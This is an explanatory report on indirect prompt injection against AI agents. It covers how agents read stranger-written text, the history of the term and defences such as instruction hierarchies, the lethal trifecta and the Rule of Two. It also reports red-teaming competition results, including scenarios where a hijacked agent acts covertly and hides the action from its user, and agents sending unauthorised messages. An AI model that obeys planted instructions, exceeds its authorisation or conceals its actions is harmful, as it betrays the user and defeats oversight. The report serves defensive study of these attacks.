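# Prompt injection against AI agents that can act, and why the risk is already here

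## How a stranger's text can steer an AI agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI program that reads text and writes text in reply. The attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from someone entitled to give them. If the software is only a chatbot, the damage is usually limited to a wrong or embarrassing answer. An AI agent, however, is a language model that is connected to tools and chooses which steps to take to complete a task. Someone who can steer an agent may be able to steal emails from the user's account, take money from the user's card or install code on the user's computer.

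In an indirect prompt injection, someone who is neither an agent's user nor its developer steers the agent by placing instructions in content it will read, such as an email. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the user's machine.

### The agent loop

For years the word "agent" had no settled meaning. The programmer Simon Willison gathered 211 definitions from Twitter users before choosing a short one of his own. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) wrote that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He considered adding that a user sets the goal but left it out because in some systems one model sets the goal for another.

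Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, describes the loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, using the company's programming agent Codex as his example. The program around the model first combines the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request into one long input. This input is called the context, and it contains all the text the model has when it decides what to do next, regardless of who wrote it. The model then either writes a final answer or makes a tool call, which is a request that software carries out, such as sending an email or running a command. After a tool call, the program does the work, adds the result to the end of the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer without making another call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

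The model can act on a mailbox or a disk only by writing requests, which ordinary software carries out with whatever access the user has granted. Limits on that access are therefore enforced outside the model, and they may not cover every tool. For example, Codex restricts which files and networks its own command-running tool can reach, but tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

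Tool results also stay in the model's context, because each new query includes the earlier messages and results, at least until the conversation grows so long that the program condenses it. A paragraph that the agent fetched at its third step is normally still there at its thirtieth. Codex attaches a role to each entry in its first prompt and ranks the developer's entries above the user's, but a language model has no firm internal boundary between instructions and material to work on.

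### An inbox, a stranger and a forwarded document

Suppose a user asks her AI agent to summarize the emails that came in overnight. When she set it up, she let it read her mail, open her documents and send messages. The agent's model makes a tool call to her mail software, which returns the new messages.

One of them comes from a stranger and contains a request, addressed to the assistant rather than to her, for a copy of a certain document. That text is now in the same context as her own request for a summary.

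The model treats the stranger's request as part of its task and makes another tool call to forward the document. The mail software sends it because the request is well formed and comes from a program that has the user's permission. The user gets her summary and may see no sign that anything else happened.

The stranger had no authority to send that document, but the agent did, and he got the agent to use it for him without breaking into anything. Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, applied the term to agents that browse the web. In *AI Injection Attacks* (2025), he described how an agent that mistakes a page's text for its user's instructions can share the user's private data or spend from the user's wallet.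 The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further in December 2025. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* called for developers to regard the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that the confusion is part of the technology itself.

Forbidding an agent to act on anything it finds in an email, the obvious defense, would also prevent much of what people want it to do. OpenAI tests its personal agents on everyday tasks such as unsubscribing from email lists, which an agent can hardly do without following directions in someone else's message. The agent therefore has to tell welcome directions from unwelcome ones.

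Taking away the agent's access has a similar drawback. Lawrence accepts that an agent without access to the user's data and credentials could do little harm under a stranger's influence. But it also could not book a restaurant table, order flowers and email a reminder to the user's wife, which is the kind of task that attracts customers.

### How the problem got its name

In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection", and a Twitter user speculated about a "prompt-injection attack" the same month. The name "prompt injection" spread only in September, when Willison (2022) proposed it independently in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He was commenting on examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, to translate a sentence that contained an instruction,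 and the model followed the instruction. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain a trick.

Willison borrowed the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, a well-known flaw in websites. A careless site pastes whatever a visitor typed into a command for its database, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that it never executes the text. Willison hoped that makers of language models could offer a similar separation. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added a note to his first post saying that the separation looked extremely difficult,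 if not impossible, with the way models were then built.

The first public prompt injection attack was on a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup had set to answer any tweet that mentioned remote work. Within days, users had it posting nonsense and a threat against the president. The episode was mostly funny because the bot could only post replies, and the people steering it were also the people talking to it.

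The indirect form, in which someone other than the user supplies the instructions, entered the literature a few months later with *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested it on Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Text that the model retrieved could change what these applications did, including whether and how they called other software. The paper lists the harms to expect, including data theft, fraud, manipulated summaries and instructions that spread from one user to the next.

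Their worked demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed. They still said only that an attack "could be possible" on a personal assistant that reads email, looks up private data and sends email. They also noticed that the attacker did not always have to spell out the steps. A model given only the goal could work out some of them itself, so the attacker could use the same skill that makes an agent useful to its owner. This has mattered more as models have improved.

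### Jailbreaks, software bugs and other neighbours

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse them because both use cleverly chosen text. A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make a model break its rules, for instance to obtain instructions the developer trained it to withhold. An indirect prompt injection harms the user, and the action it causes may not break any rule. Forwarding a document, for example, is a normal task for an email assistant. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does not help much here, since the action is wrong because of who requested it.

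Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Under his definition, which the web note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. But *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, from the security vendor Pillar Security, points out that two widely used reference lists of AI security threats, from the nonprofit OWASP and from MITRE, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A success rate for "prompt injection" may therefore describe users attacking their own chatbots, which doesn't show what strangers can do to an agent's owner.

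Prompt injection also differs from an ordinary software flaw, which is usually a mistake in particular lines of code. Once the developer corrects those lines and users install the correction, the same attack stops working. In the inbox example, there is no faulty line to correct. The mail software fetched mail it had permission to fetch, the model wrote a valid tool call, and the software carried it out. A vendor can block one route, for instance by refusing to forward documents to unknown addresses. This may be well worth doing, but it leaves the model as easy to manipulate as before. In a passage that appears in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the NCSC's author wrote that it is "very possible" that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

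Prompt injection is sometimes hard to tell apart from other failures, even for specialists. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that he could get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run harmful code. Willison (2026) at first discussed the case as prompt injection. A reader then objected that the model had never followed an instruction from the attacker's website. Willison agreed that the agent's working environment had misled it, and called this a "confused environment" attack. The distinction may make no practical difference to the computer's owner, but it matters for counting cases. So does the separate possibility that a model acts against its operators' intentions with no outside party steering it.

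### Who has such an agent

The email assistant in the Greshake paper was mostly a forecast in 2023. In the autumn of 2026, two of the largest technology companies began offering such assistants to the public. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), dated 8 September, presented a personal agent that would act "proactively" to help people meet their goals. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave that figure to financial analysts on 21 October, Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*.

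OpenAI launched its rival product, Dots, at the end of September, at first only for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened Dots to those paying $20 and brought it to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. She gives no user count.

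Both products can reach a user's emails, logins and calendar, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). Capelouto (2026) noted at the launch, in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, that Dots also connect to the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams. Other people can write in a user's inbox, calendar and chat channels. In the inbox example, the user had at least just asked for a summary and might have been looking at the screen. An agent that works "proactively", without being prompted, can come across a stranger's text while its owner is asleep.

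Ten million is the number of accounts people set up. How many of those people connected an inbox, or still used Muse a week later, is unknown, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on Muse's exposed users in two countries in October than as an estimate. It also leaves out Dots, a similar agent from the startup Instinct and the programming agents that developers run all day. The total is unknown, but the trend toward more exposure is clearer. Lawrence anticipated it in 2025, when he described product teams racing to add powers such as completing purchases, each afraid that a less cautious competitor would take the market.

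### What would make the risk immediate

A danger can be possible in principle without being immediate. Few people might use the exposed products, criminals might not attack them or might try and fail, or a fix might already exist and only need installing. Each of these possibilities can be tested.

For the risk to be here already, exposed agents must be in use and a stranger's text must be able to steer them. An agent is exposed if it reads text that strangers can write and can also do something its owner would regret. Usage figures can establish only the first condition. Establishing the second requires a demonstration on the product as the company ships it, because a weakness in a laboratory model may not be exploitable in a product with several layers of protection.

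This test requires that attackers be trying to steer agents. In October 2025, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, predicted that adversaries would spend "significant time and resources" on making the company's agent fall for these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*). The prediction carries weight because of his position, but it does not show that attacks are happening. Evidence of that would be planted instructions (the text an indirect prompt injection uses to try to steer the agent) found outside the laboratory and written by people who were not doing research.

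Harm must have occurred, meaning that a person or organisation lost data, money or control of a system partly because of a planted instruction. A researcher's demonstration does not meet this condition, and neither does a weakness that the vendor fixed before anyone abused it. This is the hardest of the four conditions to check from outside, because victims may never learn what their agent did, and companies that do learn have reasons to keep quiet.

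Finally, prompt injection may have no complete remedy of the kind that exists for SQL injection, which developers can prevent by using parameterised queries throughout. A defence that stops 99 attempts in 100 still leaves an agent exposed, because an attacker who can send one email can send a hundred. The NCSC assumes that some risk will always remain, and advises developers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes its warning that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case" for a language model. Partial defences still matter a great deal in judging how large the danger is. By the summer of 2026 even Willison, a longtime sceptic, thought that the AI companies' training had made the attack much harder to pull off, though he still advised against deploying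 an agent anywhere that a single successful attack could do irreversible damage.

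## Why a language model does not keep data and instructions apart

To the programmer who assembles it, an agent's context looks orderly, with the developer's rules in one place and the fetched email in another. The model receives it as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. From all the tokens so far, the model calculates a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A tool call comes about in this way, just as a line of poetry does. In notation, the model computes

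P(next token | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

and the x's include the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email alike.

Developers use special marker tokens to show where a user's message starts or a tool result ends, and outsiders normally cannot write a genuine marker. But the markers are input tokens too, and they affect the output only as far as the model has been trained to respond to them. An operating system, by contrast, protects a file by checking which account is asking and denying access to unauthorized ones, however the request is worded.

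### Telephones and databases

Engineers have dealt with mixed channels before. In the 1960s AT&T's telephone network carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could call for free. A toy whistle from a cereal box made the right note. The security writer Bruce Schneier retold the story in 2024 in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*. AT&T changed the tones, made them more complicated and tried to keep them secret, but each change stopped only particular tricks. The general fix came in the 1980s, when a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved control signals to a separate channel that callers could not reach.

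Parameterised queries brought a similar separation to websites. Schneier thought that neither approach would work yet for language models, because mixing data and instructions is part of what makes them useful. For example, a user who gives a model a style guide wants that text to change how the model writes. Schneier still expected that some researcher would eventually find a way to separate the two.

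David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks the database comparison itself does harm. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains that a database engine already executes commands but only stores values, and parameterised queries work by enforcing that distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data more clearly, but these methods only approximate a boundary that the underlying technology lacks.

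David C's worry is partly practical, because security staff who learned their trade on websites may expect a similar fix and trust a product that promises to "stop" prompt injection. Websites adopted safer defaults against SQL injection only after about a decade of break-ins, and he fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for this weakness. Willison, who named prompt injection, maintains that it has the same underlying problem as SQL injection. The two positions are compatible, because attacks with the same cause may still need different fixes.

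### Teaching a model to rank its sources

If a model has no built-in way to rank instructions by authority, training may be able to supply one. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first widely known attempt in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything that came back from a tool. They trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted. The resulting version of GPT-3.5 Turbo also resisted some kinds of attack that were not in its training, though it sometimes refused harmless requests.

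OpenAI still uses this approach, now with four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. Its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains why the training is hard. A model may fail a test because the instruction was too complicated, rather than because it obeyed the wrong party. The second model that grades the answers can make mistakes. The model in training can also score well by refusing nearly everything. The company therefore wrote very simple tasks, such as answering only "yes" or "no" when a lower-ranked message contained a conflicting request, and checked the answers with a short program. On a test of conflicts between developer and user, the model's score rose from 0.83 to 0.95. On conflicts between system and developer, it stayed at 0.86.

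Training of this kind makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions, but an attacker can search for wording that the model is still likely to follow. With a parameterised query, there is no such wording to find. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. A hundred copies of one email may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do much better than 63%.

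In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside models to see what the training had achieved. They placed identical passages of ordinary web text between different role markers, then trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect. They then applied it to real users' messages that they had relabelled as tool results. If the models kept track of the label, the classifier should have assigned a high probability to "tool". Instead, the average probability it assigned to "user" ranged from 76% to 88% across four models. Text that read like a user's message had nearly the same internal effect as text inside the user's marker.

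The resemblance also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% when the planted command registered least as the user's words to 70% when it registered most. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist attacks mainly by recognising familiar patterns, which would explain why models score well on published tests and then fail against people who keep trying. Recognising patterns does protect against familiar attacks, which succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model in the same study. Ye and colleagues tested only four small to medium-sized models and leave larger ones to future work.

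### When the user wants the agent to obey what it reads

Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly would have a problem. Wallace and colleagues assumed, for that version of their training, that the model should ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. But a programmer may tell an agent to carry out a ticket, which is an entry in the team's list of bugs and requests. The ticket reaches the model as a tool result, the lowest rank, even though the user has just told the agent to follow it. The agent has to follow some of the ticket's instructions to do the task, but if it follows all of them, it will also follow any that an attacker has added.

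Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, call such work "context-dependent", because the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way. They distinguish five forms:

- The user names the tool for the next step, and the agent must keep to that choice after reading new material.
- The agent copies a value, such as an account number, from a document into a tool call.
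- The agent takes one of two courses depending on a fact it looks up.
- The agent works something out from what it reads, such as which offer is cheapest, and acts on the answer.
- The user hands over authority outright by telling the agent to follow a file's instructions.

Of the 41 published defences the survey collected up to October 2025, 34 could not support tasks in which the agent must follow instructions in material it reads, such as "do what this ticket asks". These defences judge an action by whether it follows from the user's own words, which in this case don't include the ticket's contents. None of the five test suites the survey examined included tasks of this type, so a defence could score well by cutting the agent off from the material it needed. The count is a year old and covers research designs rather than commercial products, but such tasks are common in office work and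 programming.

Even when nobody is attacking, agents can struggle to follow only the requests their owner has authorised. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested agents on 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests. The agent's owner had authorised one, such as updating a tracker, but not the other, which was to message someone outside the organisation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, its newer GPT-5.4 in 34% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the owner added that outside messages needed her approval, GPT-5.2 sent them in 12% of cases and the other two models sent none.

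An explicit limit helps a lot, and the newer OpenAI model did better than the older one. But most people delegate a task in one sentence and expect common sense to supply the limits. A new human assistant also has trouble judging unstated limits in the first week, and learns them from later requests. In a separate experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, agents also overstepped less often when they had a record of earlier, legitimate requests, although an attacker who could influence that record could exploit it.

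### False data without a planted command

Some attacks contain no command. Suppose someone emails an agent to ask for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should probably pay if that is true. If it pays when the department head has not approved the refund, it has believed a false claim, as a clerk might, but it hasn't confused data with instructions.

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of prompt injection which it calls parameter poisoning. The user asks for a payment, and the agent makes it using a false account number from something it read. The agent has used the correct tool at the correct moment, so a safeguard that looks for unexpected actions finds none. With no defence, the false value reached the tool call in 93% of 144 test cases on one model and 58% on another.

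Blocking all outside values would not work either, because whether a source deserves trust depends on what the agent uses it for. An agent can reasonably use a traveller's review to find a hotel with quiet rooms, but not to decide where to send the deposit. A fixed ranking of sources cannot make this distinction because it gives the review the same rank in both cases.

Specialists disagree over whether such deception is prompt injection. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* classes it as indirect prompt injection, and the survey of the 41 defences counts fabricated facts among its attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reject the usual description of prompt injection as "instructions hidden in data" and ask instead whether an action suits its full context, including who is asking, on what authority and whose information is at stake. On their account, a planted command and a forged approval are both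 false claims to authority. David C uses the term more narrowly, for cases where the agent treats an outsider's text as an instruction. Willison also distinguishes such deception from prompt injection, calling the Claude Code case in August 2026 a "confused environment".

The narrower sense is better for counting cases and judging remedies. Separating instructions from data as strictly as Signaling System 7 does would stop planted commands but not forged approvals, just as a parameterised query does not stop a visitor from entering a false address. The wider sense matters more to the agent's owner, who loses the money in both cases.

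### When confusion becomes harm

A model that mistakes data for instructions can do only what its tools allow. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let a stranger steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one prevents the theft, because the stranger then has nothing to steal, no way to reach the model, or no way to get the data out.

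Willison's account is useful because each of the three capabilities seems reasonable alone, and users add them one at a time. Access to a mailbox can supply all three at once, since it holds private messages, accepts text from anyone and can send mail. But his account describes data theft, and other harms don't require all three capabilities.

| Harm | What the agent needs besides a stranger's text | Full trifecta? |
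|---|---|---|
| Private emails reach the stranger | Access to the emails and a way to send data out | Yes |
| The user's files disappear | Permission to delete | No |
| Money goes to the stranger | Permission to pay | No |
| Harmful code runs on the computer | Permission to run commands | No |
| The user gets a false summary | Nothing more | No |

One could stretch "communicate with the outside" to cover a payment, but not a deletion. An agent with no network access and no secrets to read can still erase a project by following an instruction in a document.

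Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the scheme. Its first property is processing untrusted input. Its second covers access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and its third covers changing anything as well as communicating. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The rule therefore covers the payment and most deletions that matter. Willison welcomed it but objected, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without sensitive access. Meta's example of a permitted design is a research assistant that browses without the user's logins and can fill in forms on any site. A stranger might use it to submit spam, though not to read the user's email.

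The trifecta is therefore a good test for one serious harm. To check for the others, the agent's owner has to ask what it could do on a stranger's behalf that she could not undo.

### People are deceived too

When Schneier published his essay, a reader replied that human assistants can be tricked too, and that employers trust them anyway and check their work. This is a good point, because companies still rely on employees to handle email even though fraudsters send them phishing messages with false invoices and forged requests from the boss. Companies limit what one deceived employee can do. They require a second signature for a large payment, and a call to a number already on file before changing bank details. David C endorses a similar principle for language models: a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

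Schneier answered that it matters how often people and machines make mistakes, but also whether they make the same kinds. Employers have millennia of experience with human error and have built their checks around it. A bookkeeper may believe a forged letter from the director, but she is unlikely to mistake a sentence on a supplier's website for an instruction from the director. Ye's experiments suggest that a model can make an error much like the second mistake.

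Copies of a model are also more alike than two bookkeepers, who differ in temperament and experience. Millions of users may rely on copies of one model, so a text that deceives one copy is likely to deceive many. The same text can also deceive models from other companies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used an attacking program, which knew the target agent's instructions, to refine deceptive emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best of those emails then worked unchanged on three models from OpenAI and Google in 63% to 93% of cases.

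People are not always the safer choice, however. Willison reports an experiment in which Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into the approval requests that 1,053 paid testers saw while working with its programming agent. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that its automatic checker would have blocked 89% of the same commands. This weakens the idea that human approval is a dependable safeguard. The experiment measured how carefully people read approval requests, so it is little evidence of how they would respond to a phishing email.

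People can be deceived too, and companies still employ them, so an agent need not be impossible to deceive to be worth using. Personal agents would be more reassuring if they came with the limits that companies place on new employees, but those limits would remove much of their appeal.

### Impossible, or only unsolved?

Present language models receive instructions and data through a single channel and have no mechanism that guarantees the two stay separate. Several years of training have reduced the confusion without removing it, but nobody has proved that a language model cannot keep instructions and data apart. David C doubts that a complete fix will come, while Ye and colleagues list a clean internal separation of roles as an open research question. For some tasks, designs that enforce a boundary outside the model can already give firm guarantees by restricting what the agent may do.

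Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that an agent cannot avoid errors when a false claim looks identical to a true one after every check available to it. Suppose the agent is told that the department head approved a refund. The approval may be real, or an attacker may have invented it. Because the agent has the same information in both cases, it must pay with the same probability, p. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to one, so lowering either raises the other.

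The result would also hold for a human clerk or any future machine, because it depends on missing information rather than on how language models work. It doesn't determine which error is worse, since that can depend on the amount at stake. If one such email in a thousand is false, paying every time may be sensible when the amount is a bus fare but reckless when it is a year's payroll.

The theorem applies only if the agent cannot tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it does not prove that such a pair always exists, because that depends on what the particular agent can verify. An agent could distinguish the two refund requests by checking for a cryptographic signature from the department head, looking at the approvals register or asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but this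 is a forecast about how people will use agents and not part of the proof.

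## Controlled tests of how often agents are hijacked

The proof by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian covers messages that an agent cannot tell apart. Most attacks are cruder. A careful reader would notice differences between a stranger's email asking for a password reset and the user's own request, so in practice it matters how often an agent misses them. To measure this, researchers build simulated banks, offices and code repositories, plant instructions in them and count how often the agent follows them.

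### How a test case works

A test might use an agent that handles a bank account. The researchers give it a harmless task, such as adding up what the user spent in March. They choose an action the user would not want, such as changing the password, and a place where an outsider could write text that the agent will read, such as the record of an incoming payment. They also write a short program that checks the agent's tool calls afterwards to see whether it changed the password. Because the bank is simulated, nobody loses money, and the researchers can repeat the test on as many models as they like.

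The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. A program can measure it reliably when the harm is a tool call, but a person or a second language model has to judge when the harm is in the wording of a reply, such as a summary that omits something important. The rate doesn't measure whether the agent did its own job, so an agent that ignored every email would have a perfect score of 0%.

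The best-known collection of such cases is AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) used a recent version with 949 cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's. The cases take place in a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service and office. The attacker controls only what the agent's tools return and cannot see the developer's instructions, much like a real outside attacker.

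AgentDojo made results repeatable, but a fixed list of attacks soon becomes outdated because developers can train their models against it while attackers switch to new ones. A good score on an old list may then show only that the model recognises familiar patterns, which Ye and colleagues think is how models mostly resist attacks.

In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou argued that such lists give a false sense of security. He drew on an earlier contest on the Gray Swan Arena, a public website where people compete to break AI systems. Participants got agents to break their rules 60,000 times, about once every 25 conversations, and between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. The summary of his talk also gives a success rate of 100%. Both figures can be right only if 100% is the share of agents that failed at least once and one in 25 is the rate per conversation.

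Contests of this kind and automated attack programs have largely replaced fixed lists for judging new models. Both can produce adaptive attacks, which the attacker tailors to a particular model or defence. AgentDojo is now used mainly as a common benchmark for comparing research methods.

### The 2026 competition

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI laboratories. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Not counting duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded, an overall rate of 3.2%.

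AgentDojo covers only agents that call tools. The contest had 18 scenarios of that type, set in shops, clinics, banks and automated homes. It also had 15 for programming agents, several of them in copies of real open-source projects, and 8 for agents that use a screen, mouse and keyboard. The designers chose harmful actions that were close to the user's task. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wanted it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The list of tools would not look suspicious, since marking emails as read is part of sorting a mailbox.

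Attackers succeeded against every model at least some of the time. Their success rate was lowest against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of about 19,600. These rates exclude four scenarios from an opening round. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 remaining scenarios, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. The models were about a year old or older by December 2026, so the rates show how things stood around the start of that year.

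| Type of agent | Scenarios | Attack success rate, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Calls tools | 18 | 4.82% |
| Operates a screen | 8 | 3.13% |
| Writes code | 15 | 2.51% |

Rates vary widely between models, and also with what the agent is doing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was hijacked in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a screen, nearly double its rate with ordinary tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the rate for coding was low because they built those scenarios from transcripts of real programming sessions, which resemble what the models saw in safety training. If they are right, agents are more vulnerable when connected to tools unlike those in their safety training.

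### Attacks that the user never sees

A user normally reads only the agent's final reply. Most products keep a log of tool calls, but it can be so long that few people would go through it. The contest therefore required participants both to make the agent take the harmful action and to keep its final reply from hinting that anything had happened.

A program, a language model, or both judged each entry. The program looked for the harmful tool call. The language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, and an attack had to score above 7 on each. Seven scenarios used only the program, so attacks there did not have to stay hidden, and two used only the language model.

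This rule lowers the published rates. About 16% of the attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro ended in the harmful action, and the reply also passed in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. On Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the harmful actions came with a reply that passed. Dividing its published rate of 0.5% by 23.7% suggests that Opus 4.5 did what the attacker wanted in roughly 2% of attempts, about four times the published rate. In the cases where the reply did not pass, the user has some chance of noticing, but only after the agent has done the damage, such as deleting a file.

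Models that resisted attacks better were not always more likely to disclose the attacks that succeeded. Among the three Claude models, those that obeyed attackers less often also hid it less often. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to hijack than the older Nova 1 Premier, but once hijacked, it hid this from the user more often, 37.8% of the time compared with 33.2%.

Lee and colleagues turned this distinction into a measure in August 2026. They call a successful attack overt if the final reply reveals it and covert if the reply does not. Each success falls into one class or the other, so

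attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate.

Two attacks with the same overall rate can thus affect users very differently. After an overt attack, the user can cancel a payment or change a password within minutes, but after a covert one she goes on trusting the agent, perhaps for weeks. The researchers also showed that an attacker can aim for the covert outcome. They designed an attack for this purpose, and on all four models its covert rate was 3.79 to 12.01 percentage points above the highest covert rate among the earlier attacks they tried.

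The models included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind the best models of August 2026, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models. The measure should remain useful after those figures are out of date, but it is limited because "covert" describes only the agent's reply. A user may still discover the theft on her bank statement, though she may have no similar record of deleted files or leaked emails.

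### Better models are not automatically safer

More capable models tended to be hijacked slightly less often in the contest, but the relationship was weak and may be due to chance. The results give no support to the opposite idea, that more capable models are easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. Capability would therefore account for about a tenth of the variation in attack success rates between models. With so few models, a correlation this strong would turn up about 30% of the time even if there were no relationship.

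Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, smaller models were hijacked more often: 0.5% of the time for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a company trains its models matters more than how clever they are. This is partly good news, because companies can change their training, but getting better at science or mathematics is unlikely to be enough to make models safe from hijacking.

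### What the contest leaves uncertain

Participants had information that a real attacker, such as a stranger sending an email, would lack unless he had found it some other way. They saw the whole conversation before the planted text, knew the exact tool call they had to cause and could watch the agent respond. The organisers also had the vendors' filters switched off, so the contest tested the models without the extra protection they have in many products. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for a single exchange and warn against reading them as the frequency of successful attacks in the real world.

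Calling these rates an upper bound is a little too strong. They count only hijacks that the judges accepted, and they average experts' work with beginners' failed experiments. Effort was very uneven, and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. An organised criminal group would resemble those few more than the average entrant. Participants also had only one planted text and one turn to use it, whereas a real attacker can send a second email that builds on the first.

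Uneven effort could also have distorted the ranking of models. Gray Swan guarded against this by giving the models random names that differed for each participant, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. Anthropic proposed the contest and its models came out best, so it matters that participants did not know which model they were attacking and could hardly have gone easy on a favourite.

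The organisers turned off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, on every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most people who give an agent a complicated job today leave reasoning on. In the only direct comparison, a later rerun of a collection of successful attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning on and 35% with it off. A five-point gap on one model is at most weak evidence that reasoning helps, and the model with the worst rate in the contest had reasoning on.

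### How small rates add up

The earlier calculation for 100 attempts against a defence that stops 99% of them works for any rate. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

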